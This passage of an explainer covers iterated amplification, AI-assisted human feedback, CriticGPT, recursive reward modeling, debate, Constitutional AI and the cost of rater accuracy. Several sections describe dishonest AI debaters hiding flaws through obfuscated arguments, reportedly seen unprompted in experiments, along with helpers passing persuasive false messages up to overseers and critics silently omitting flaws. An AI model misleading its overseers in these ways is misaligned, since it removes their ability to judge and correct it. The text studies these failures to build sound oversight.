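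All this assumes that failures are rare on every question. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, taking a majority vote of three raises the error rate to 65 percent. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. In *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to his approach, he awarded $3,000 for an argument that security amplification is likely to be harder than one might think.

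### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is a critique with Christiano's replies inserted. The two agree that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but they disagree about whether amplification can preserve alignment anyway.

Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese although the person inside does not, whereas Searle used the example to argue that the room does not understand Chinese. On Yudkowsky's view, the person's wishes have no influence on what the system says. If the room ordered dinner in Chinese, the person could not make it order their favorite dish. Yudkowsky concludes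 that people's good intentions govern only what those people understand.

His test case is a team of people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and work for one day each. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires a solid understanding of calculus. If they could do it only by blindly following some larger program, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the technique for good or harmful ends.

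Christiano thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far cognitive work can be divided, and he wants to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differ. He also expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had little time.

If Christiano is right that the disagreement is about dividing work, the experiments on factored cognition also bear on alignment. Ought's judges wanted to get the claims right but still let false ones through, because they saw only one step and the evidence that would have warned them was elsewhere. Yudkowsky worries about a more severe form of this failure. Wentworth adds that a very large tree may select for messages that persuade. A helper deep in the tree might ignore its question and return an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else.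 If the argument is catchy enough, each person passes it on to the next level up, whether or not it is true.

Distillation raises a different worry because, as Yudkowsky observes, developers can easily train for a property they can test, but not for the absence of everything else. In his example, a developer can check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes by running it, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send cellphone signals.

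A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would have that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky calls this the central interesting idea in the proposal, but he argues that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose moves scholars could not distinguish from his. A system that could imitate people that well would already be very powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe before they could use it.

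Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible, and his approach does not depend on it. He expects imperfect copies to make many mistakes, but wants to ensure that none are deliberate attempts to do harm. For that he relies on two things: the work on worst-case behavior mentioned earlier, and giving the overseer some insight into how the model makes decisions. A second model could provide that insight, for example, by sharing the first model's parameters and explaining its actions. Christiano writes that if someone persuaded him that either the worst-case work or this kind of insight was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

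The overseer can only use methods that don't slow the system down too much. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors, comparing them wherever they disagreed and throwing out those that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, because developers of less careful systems would get ahead. By then he had lost confidence in faster versions of the idea and become more optimistic about verification and about tools for looking inside models.

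The discussion under the exchange also covers whether training gives a model the aims it rewards. Yudkowsky's analogy is natural selection, which optimized our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people with hundreds of other goals. Christiano replies that nothing in natural selection worked to prevent this, whereas developers can train a model on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behavior, and can use an overseer about as intelligent as the model. He also thinks developers have an easier task, because training a model to accept correction is more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to pursue one precise goal.

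These differences weaken the analogy, but they do not show that the precautions would work, because developers can only build the test situations they think of. Christiano also rewarded doubts about docility itself, giving his contest's largest listed award, $5,000, to the researcher Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning it in small pieces. That difficulty is plausible, since someone who sees only a narrow subquestion may not know whether the answer will help people stay in control.

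### Flaws that nobody can locate

So far, H has been able to reject an answer after finding the mistake in it. A dishonest model might keep H from doing so by choosing how to break down the problem. Researchers have studied this danger mainly in debate, a training method in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In the recursive form of debate, one model splits its claim into subclaims, and the other picks the subclaim it considers false. They then argue about that subclaim in the same way, until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

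In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain how this can go wrong, using an example they credit to Barnes. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. Both debaters know the claim is false because a fast test shows it. The dishonest debater then divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten subclaims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. If one of the ten subclaims is false at every level, an honest opponent who can only guess has a one in a thousand chance of following the flaw through three levels.

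In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater turns an easy question into hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this happened without prompting in earlier experiments. IDA has the same problem if a copy of the model tries to mislead H, because H may be certain that a long answer contains an error but unable to tell which part is wrong.

An earlier remedy required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up the savings that make debate attractive. Prover-estimator debate instead allows the honest side to say how likely each subclaim is to be false, without having to find the false one. One debater, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator:

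1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
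5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the example of the large number, Bob can say that the claim is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is wrong, but that he has no idea which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with what he said. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

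Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. If d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its parts, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. Against any Alice there is also a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Honest answers therefore pay best if η is small enough. Developers could also use the threshold as a check, since an average reward well below it would show that training had not succeeded.

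The first result depends on strong assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subquestion in her own breakdown correctly, with rare exceptions, and the human judgments at the bottom must be right. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The number ρ measures how much doubt can grow. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, because a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

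Stability makes the result much more useful for some questions than for others. To tell honest answers from dishonest ones, η has to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and Bob's work grows with 1/η². When every step has to hold, as in the claim that none of several hundred files contains a security hole, this takes more work than checking each step individually. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, because it includes a term that is about 17 million times larger for ten subclaims than for two. The method is best suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests to make her case even if Bob doubts each of them a little.

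Stability matters only for getting true claims accepted. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by doubting its parts, and the protocol then rejects it. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the six authors found and corrected the error. The result also concerns ideal players, and does not show that ordinary training would produce them.

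### One round of assistance and many

Most of these objections are much weaker if a person uses AI help only once, to judge one output. When an AI critic points to a faulty line in a program, the person can check that line, whether or not the rest of the program can be divided into pieces that are as easy to check. The help also need not be very reliable. If it raised the share of correct ratings from 70 to 75 percent, it would improve the training signal even though a quarter of the ratings were still wrong. If the process were repeated over many rounds, however, those wrong ratings would affect the AI helpers used in later rounds.

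A human rater does not have to trust the critic's aims, as long as the rater can confirm the flaw it reports. Confirming flaws catches false alarms, but if a critic consistently failed to mention one kind of flaw, the rater would have no reason to notice. Obfuscation also remains possible within a single round, because a critic may have good grounds to think that a long argument is wrong without being able to show where. The rater then has to decide how far to believe the critic's probability that the argument is wrong, with no specific flaw to check.

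A single round of AI-assisted feedback extends human judgment only to tasks that a person can judge with help from today's models, which excludes the hardest tasks IDA was meant for. Developers could go further by training a better critic on the assisted ratings and giving it to the raters of the next model. They would then be running IDA, and each new critic would also miss whatever the previous raters had missed.

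## What is AI-assisted human feedback, and how does it differ from AI feedback?

In AI-assisted human feedback, a person rates a model's answers with the help of an AI system. It corresponds to the reward-based version of IDA, in which the amplified system rates answers instead of writing them. Christiano and colleagues had this version in mind for many applications. In the transit example, X would propose two designs, and H would consult copies of X about each before saying which was better.

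With a reward to maximize, X can find a design that H and the helpers would never have thought of, as long as they recognize it as better when they see it. But X is also rewarded for a design that looks better to them but isn't, so the help has to be good enough to expose such designs.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use the term "AI-assisted human feedback" for this way of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. They studied one simple kind of help, a written critique of the answer.

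### One training step

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a critique from CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to comment on code. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT comments that this is insecure, partly because someone could give another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir-private" would pass the check.

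Suppose that the policy writes this answer and also a second one that compares the folders properly. One step of reinforcement learning from AI-assisted human feedback then goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the prompt and writes the two answers.
2. The critic reads the prompt and each answer, and comments on the lines that look faulty.
3. A person reads the prompt, the answers and the comments. The person checks whether a file in "/safedir-private" really would get through, finds that it would, and chooses the second answer.
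4. The reward model learns to predict this choice.
5. The reward model's scores on new answers train the policy.

Apart from the critic's comments and the person's use of them, the process is ordinary RLHF. In the simplest design, the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, and must predict what a person would decide with the critic's help. This is a form of distillation, because one fast model learns to reproduce the judgments of a person and a critic working together.

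The critic can be useful even if it misses some flaws. Suppose again that 60 percent of unaided raters prefer a flawed answer because it reads better, so it scores 0.41 higher than the sound one. Suppose also that the critic finds the flaw only half the time, and that 80 percent of raters choose the sound answer when a comment points out the flaw. Then 60 percent of raters choose the sound answer overall (half of 80 percent plus half of 40 percent), and the sound answer scores 0.41 higher.

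This benefit reaches the policy only if the reward model learns to recognize similar flaws in new answers. If the reward model can't tell a secure path check from an insecure one, correct ratings won't help much. Developers could also give the reward model the critic's comments as input, but they would then have to run the critic on every answer the policy generates during training.

### What the judge sees

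RLAIF changes who makes the decision, whereas assistance changes what information the judge has. Developers can make either change without the other, which gives four combinations:

| Method | What the judge sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Prompt and answers | A person |
| AI-assisted human feedback | Prompt, answers and AI comments | A person |
| RLAIF | Prompt and answers, often with written principles | A model |
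| RLAIF with a critic | Prompt, answers and AI comments | A model |

A person who reads an AI's critique can reject it. In one experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors wrote code reviews starting from a draft that contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own. The contractors were writing reviews rather than choosing between answers, but raters who do choose need the same freedom to disregard a bad comment.

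### Training the critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. In one example, the model summarized the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater could easily miss this but can check it in seconds, because the story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The method depends on the critique being easier to check than the answer.

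The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to be able to recognize any mistake that the writer could recognize. They made the model critique even perfect summaries. To avoid asking for pointless critiques, they also trained it to estimate the chance that an answer was flawed. In another task, it estimated whether a given critique was valid and helpful.

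CriticGPT instead learned by reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its critiques. This brings back the original problem with RLHF, because a rater who can't see a bug won't know that the critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by having contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

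The same contractor then ranked three AI-written critiques together with their own description of the bug. A reward model was trained to predict the rankings for overall quality, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on it. The rater knew of at least one real bug in the code, whereas a rater in ordinary RLHF may not know of any. But planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so a critic could become good at finding planted bugs and remain weaker at finding natural ones.

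A critic also has to balance missed bugs against false alarms. Longer critiques tend to cover more real problems, but they also contain more invented ones. For each answer, McAleese and colleagues searched over 28 samples and chose the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages commented on

where a larger m favors longer critiques. The best value of m depends on the rater. Someone who can run the code and reject a false alarm will benefit from a longer list than someone who believes every comment.

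### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling replaces the helper with a more capable one as the models improve. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version in which developers train a first agent, A₁, on ratings that people give without help. A₁ then helps people rate the next agent, A₂, which helps them rate A₃, and so on.

The main example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take the user far too long, so an AI helper summarizes the plot and character development, checks the grammar and assesses how well the prose flows. The user then rates the novel on that basis. Each of the helper's tasks is simpler than writing a novel. The helper also learns them by reward modeling, from people's ratings of its summaries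 and assessments.

The helper's work has to be easier to judge than the novel. A grammar check clearly is, because the user can look at the sentence it flags. A plot summary is harder to judge, because a user who hasn't read the novel can't be sure the summary leaves nothing important out, though comparing it with a few chapters would catch some errors.

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this fails for a yes-or-no answer with no explanation, since checking the answer may be as hard as working it out. They suggest also asking for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

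The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If none of the helper's tasks concerns originality, for example, the novelist could score well with a copied plot. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out. This would reduce the burden on the user, but both agents might miss the same aspect.

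Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised learning. The user and A₁ together form the amplified system, and A₂ learns from their ratings. Over successive rounds, the user does a smaller share of the work and leaves more of the details to the helpers.

### Debate

A critic trained on people's ratings learns to write critiques that people consider good. In debate, the helper instead learns to win an argument against an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the basic game for two agents, Alice and Bob:

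1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

If the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge is inclined to agree with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no statement left that could change the judge's mind.

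Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, each agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie. They describe whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. If judges reward a confident lie over a correct but complicated rebuttal, training will make the agents better at lying.

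A debate follows only one line of argument. To find the best of 1,024 destinations by comparing two at a time, an amplification tree needs ten levels, since each level halves the number of candidates. A debate can do it with two opening answers, because if Alice doesn't name the best destination, Bob can name it and win. This makes debate more efficient, but it also depends more on the opponent, since the judge won't hear about a better destination if Bob doesn't know of one.

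The helpers also have different incentives. Christiano and colleagues point out that in IDA a separate copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from an agent trained to defend its side of the main question. A debater may therefore gain by misleading the judge. Debate relies on the opponent to stop this, while IDA relies on the helpers already being aligned.

Human judges don't have to read every debate. Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model on the judges' decisions and using it to judge most of the other debates. Once the agent is trained, the developer can use its answer without running a debate.

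In the paper's only experiment, the judge was an image classifier, not a person. Two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and each revealed a few of its pixels to the classifier as evidence. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The result shows that competing agents can choose evidence that helps a limited judge, but these agents couldn't lie about the pixels, as debaters can in an ordinary debate.

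Another problem with the original theory is that an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number grows only polynomially (like a fixed power of the problem's size), even if the dishonest side can run exponentially long simulations. The prover-estimator game described earlier was a later attempt to make honest debate feasible.

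### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also uses AI-written critiques, but no judge reads them. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness, so they wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, the model improves its own answers. In one example, a prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. Bai and colleagues repeated this process to get four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised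 answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one of the principles, then answers a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the training target for the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model). If it gives the first answer 70 percent, the preference model learns to predict 70 percent rather than 100 percent.

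Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This tended to push its probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They got better results by keeping the probabilities between 40 and 60 percent.

People still judged helpfulness, so the preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. It then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. This mixture is not AI-assisted human feedback, because the people had no help from an AI critic and nobody took part in the feedback model's harmlessness comparisons.

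In RLAIF, a critic can also help the judge, as in AI-assisted human feedback, but the judge is a model instead of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as Alice and criticizes it as Bob. A weaker model, fixed throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In a longer version, Alice can reply before the vote.

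The main differences between the methods are these:

| Method | Who judges | Who helps the judge | How the helper learns | Repeated with new models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA with a learned reward | A person with copies of X | Copies of X | From the amplified system's ratings | Yes |
| RLHF with a critic like CriticGPT | A person | The critic | From people's ratings of its critiques | Optional |
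| Recursive reward modeling | A person | The previous agent | From people's ratings of its help | Yes |
| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | A person, or a model trained on people's decisions | Two debaters | By winning debates | Optional, though the debaters improve together |
| Constitutional AI | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Nobody | No helper to train | Optional |
| Debate with an AI judge (Kenton and colleagues) | A weaker model | The debaters | From the judge's votes | Optional |

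### Does AI feedback count as IDA?

Whether Constitutional AI counts as IDA depends on how broadly one defines IDA. On a broad reading, IDA is any cycle that makes a model more capable, for instance by giving it extra steps or helpers, and then trains a faster model on the results. Neither part has to involve a person. The first stage of Constitutional AI fits this description well. Extra calls for critiques and revisions produce better answers, and fine-tuning then teaches a model to give such answers directly.

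The original proposal gives this reading some support. Christiano and colleagues used H′, a model of H, to produce most of their training data, and they expected that a sophisticated X might eventually take over choosing subquestions. Bai and colleagues also point out that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from a model rather than directly from a person.

On a narrower reading, the person is essential because only H's decisions define a good answer. H′ remains tied to H by learning from those decisions, whereas an RLAIF judge need not learn from any particular person's decisions. In Constitutional AI, people write the principles in advance, and the feedback model interprets them in each case. Bai and colleagues call the method an "extreme form of scaled supervision", with human input reduced to the principles and a few examples.

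RLAIF can fall outside even the broad definition of IDA. A single call to a judge that is weaker than the policy, with no critic and no time to reason, doesn't amplify anything, though adding a critic or letting the judge reason for longer may. The answer to the forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* depends on the definition, because developers who use an amplified AI judge are practicing IDA in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

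AI-assisted human feedback is a narrower term, because a person must make the decision. Debate before a human judge qualifies. So does a reward model trained on the judge's decisions, even though the model then supplies the rewards. Writing a constitution doesn't qualify, because the people who write it don't choose between answers. The least clear case is a rater who approves an AI system's verdict without reading the answers. The decision would be recorded as human, but the training signal would be much the same as in RLAIF.

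## Why would one expect the method to be in use already?

Most of the debate about IDA treats it as a safety method, but AI-assisted human feedback could spread for purely commercial reasons. The argument that developers should already be using it has four premises:

1. Raters' mistakes limit how good models become.
2. Current models can point out many of those mistakes.
3. The help gains more than it costs.
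4. Developers want better models, whatever they think about safety.

If all four are true, a developer whose raters work without AI help gets a worse model than it could have had for the same money. Competition should then push developers to provide that help, even if they have never heard of IDA.

### Mistakes that raters miss and models find

The first premise is the weakness of RLHF that motivated IDA, which is that it depends on people being able to evaluate a model's outputs. OpenAI's August 2022 plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, treats this mostly as a problem for the future. It describes people as still "pretty good" at evaluating models, because most of what OpenAI's customers asked for was easy to supervise. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how AI can help human overseers, observe that people find outputs harder to check as they give AI systems more complex work.

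ChatGPT's training data supports the first two premises more directly. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that raters had marked "flawless" and confirmed that it had found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks did not involve code, CriticGPT's specialty. Raters were therefore missing mistakes that a model could already point out in 2024. But the number of errors doesn't show how much better ChatGPT would have been without them, or whether raters judge better when they see such comments, which experiments can test.

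Raters can also make many mistakes without limiting the model much. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, describes what seemed to be the default view in the field, that developers can always pay for more feedback and that even a few thousand samples seem good enough in practice. On that view, more accurate ratings would help little. How much they help depends on the kind of mistakes raters make.

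### The value of a more accurate comparison

Suppose first that the mistakes are random. Each rater reports the choice an ideal rater would have made with probability a, and otherwise reports the opposite, independently of everyone else. If a share P of ideal raters would prefer answer A, the share of real raters who choose A is

aP + (1 − a)(1 − P) = ½ + (2a − 1)(P − ½)

If each preference label is correct with probability a, the mistakes multiply the preferred answer's lead over an even split by 2a − 1. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy preferences, derives an equivalent formula for what a model learns from such data.

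For example, suppose 60 percent of ideal raters prefer A, a lead of 10 points over an even split. Raters who are 70 percent accurate would choose A 54 percent of the time, reducing the lead to 4 points. Raters who are 80 percent accurate would choose it 56 percent of the time, a lead of 6 points. With n comparisons, the random error in the observed share is about 0.5/√n. For the lead to be twice that error, the developer needs about 625 comparisons at 70 percent accuracy but 278 at 80 percent. Each comparison by the more accurate raters therefore provides as much information as 2.25 by the others, which is the square of the ratio between the leads, (6/4)².

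| Rater accuracy, a | 2a − 1 | Relative value of a comparison, (2a − 1)² | Comparisons needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 625 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 278 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 156 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100 |

Help is most valuable when raters are only slightly better than chance. Raising their accuracy from 60 to 70 percent makes each comparison worth four times as much, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent makes it worth only 1.8 times as much. The square rule is accurate for close preferences like this one, but if all ideal raters would agree, going from 70 to 80 percent makes each comparison worth nearly three times as much.

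The same square appears in research on how much data training needs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. If a known share ε of the preferences is flipped at random, they prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount on the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

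where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Since ε is 1 − a, the first factor is 1/(2a − 1). Keeping this limit fixed therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the policy, so it supports the scaling rather than any exact number for a frontier model.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found a similar rule for online workers who label images or answer other yes-or-no questions. The number of workers needed per question is proportional to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² and p is each worker's accuracy. Because q averages squares, a few excellent workers raise it substantially. A crowd in which 16 percent are always right and the rest guess has the same q as one in which everyone is right 70 percent of the time, even though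 its average accuracy is only 58 percent. To benefit, the developer has to identify the good workers by comparing the workers' answers.

### What the help costs

If AI help raises a rater's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, it pays for itself as long as an assisted comparison costs less than 2.25 times as much as an unaided one. Whether it stays under that limit depends mainly on how long the rater takes.

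McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing one example. Suppose a careful comparison of two programs takes equally long and the rater earns $60 an hour. An unaided comparison then costs $50, and an assisted one is worthwhile if it costs less than $112.50. If a model costs $30 per million tokens and writes 28 draft critiques of 1,000 tokens for each program, the critiques cost $1.68. If the rater also needs 20 more minutes to check the comments, the assisted comparison costs $71.68, well below the limit.

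By contrast, a two-minute comparison of two chat answers costs $2, and help can add at most $2.50. Three extra minutes of reading would cost more than that. The cost premise is therefore most plausible for slow work by skilled raters.

Training a special critic takes additional one-time work. McAleese and colleagues collected data for CriticGPT over several months, though they fine-tuned it with less computation than ChatGPT. A developer could avoid most of this work by asking an existing model for critiques.

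Even so, the savings on labor may be too small to matter much to a frontier developer. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and fine-tuning it took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. If all those hours had gone into comparisons, and AI help had raised raters' accuracy from 70 to 80 percent without taking any extra time, about 8,900 hours would have provided the same information, saving about $670,000 at $60 an hour. OpenAI could get the same information without AI help by paying for 2.25 times as many comparisons. Buying more comparisons isn't possible when only a few people in the world are qualified to judge the work, and it doesn't help when raters share the same mistakes.

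### Why systematic errors break the calculation

The formula gives the same value, 0.16, to raters who are right 30 percent of the time and raters who are right 70 percent. Both groups provide equally strong evidence, but a developer who trusts the first group learns to prefer the wrong answer. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that workers are right more often than not on average. They point out that without this assumption, a crowd that is always wrong would count as perfect, with q equal to 1. They also suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd believes. The assumption then holds automatically, but the formula measures only how quickly a developer can learn the raters' consensus, including any mistakes they share.

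Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose raters do well on easy comparisons, which make up 80 percent of the total, but badly on the hard ones, where the worse answer looks better. Two kinds of help could produce the same average:

| | Accuracy on easy comparisons | Accuracy on hard comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Help with the easy ones | 97.5% | 10% | 80% |
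| Help with the hard ones | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Under the formula, both kinds of help make a comparison worth 2.25 times as much. But help with the easy comparisons only strengthens preferences that were already correct, which the developer could also have done by buying more ratings. Help with the hard ones is worth far more than the formula suggests, because it reverses the preference on a fifth of the comparisons, which no number of unaided ratings could have done.

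AI assistance can also make raters' random errors systematic, which can make a group less accurate even if each rater becomes more accurate. Suppose all raters follow a critic that judges 80 percent of pairs correctly. They all give the same verdict on each pair, so a majority vote is also right only 80 percent of the time, however many raters vote. If unaided raters were each right 70 percent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 84 percent of the time with five raters and 92 percent with eleven. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of risk in its 2022 plan, warning that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

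### Why keep the human rater?

The four premises explain why a developer would use AI to improve its ratings, but not why it would keep paying people to rate. In the code example, a comparison by a person with AI help costs $71.68, about 43 times as much as the critiques alone. Suppose a model given the same critiques could judge at little extra cost and be right 75 percent of the time, while a person with help is right 80 percent of the time. On the scale above, the model's verdict would be worth 0.25 and the person's 0.36, so the developer would be paying about 43 times as much for 1.44 times the information.

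If all errors were random, the developer would therefore do better to replace the person with a model and buy more verdicts. The case for keeping the person depends on systematic errors. An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra verdicts eventually stop helping, and a person may catch some of the mistakes that remain. The argument for AI-assisted human feedback thus needs a fifth premise, that a person with AI help corrects enough of the AI judge's important mistakes to justify the cost.

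In a forum post from around 2024, Wei Dai asked why he could find no model other than Anthropic's Claude that used Constitutional AI, if it works about as well as RLHF. He would have expected AI companies to be "flocking to it" to save on human labor. One reply cited Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which suggested that models could produce much of the data for instruction tuning but that human preference data was still better. The reply added that models might soon label data better than people, or might already do so at some leading companies. The fifth premise may therefore have been true for Llama 3 and false for later models.

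### Commercial motives and Christiano's requirement

Better feedback has paid off commercially before. OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger. A developer that cares only about sales has reason to want more accurate ratings of code, research summaries or legal advice, because customers want these to be correct. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises the worry that scalable oversight is more like capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. If so, that is another reason to expect developers to adopt scalable oversight.

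This motive is weaker for mistakes that customers can't see either. A security hole may eventually cost a customer money, but a flattering answer can please both the rater and the customer. AI help that taught raters to mark down flattery could make the model less popular even though it was better for people. Developers are therefore most likely to pay for help with errors that customers will eventually discover, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

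Christiano saw competition as a constraint on any safety method. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he asks for AI systems that do not try to harm people and are as efficient and capable as the best systems anyone could build by any means. The method shouldn't need much more data or computation, require extra engineering for each new field, or restrict developers to particular techniques. He would count a strategy as a success if its overhead, as a share of total resources, shrank toward zero as systems became more powerful. An overhead equal to the square root of the budget would meet this test, since it would be 10 percent of a budget of 100 but only 1 percent of a budget of 10,000.

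Christiano argues that a developer cannot safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems would then come from whoever accepted the greatest risk. Regulation could prevent this within one country, but a country that held back its AI industry might be overtaken by a less careful one. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but the greater the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it.

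A method is competitive if using it leaves the developer almost no worse off. The four premises imply the stronger claim that AI-assisted feedback leaves the developer better off. It is less clear that the human labor will remain affordable. If a model works on a project for weeks, a person may need days to judge the result, even with AI help. Each comparison would then cost more as models improve, and the method would stay competitive only if developers needed fewer comparisons.

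### What people forecast

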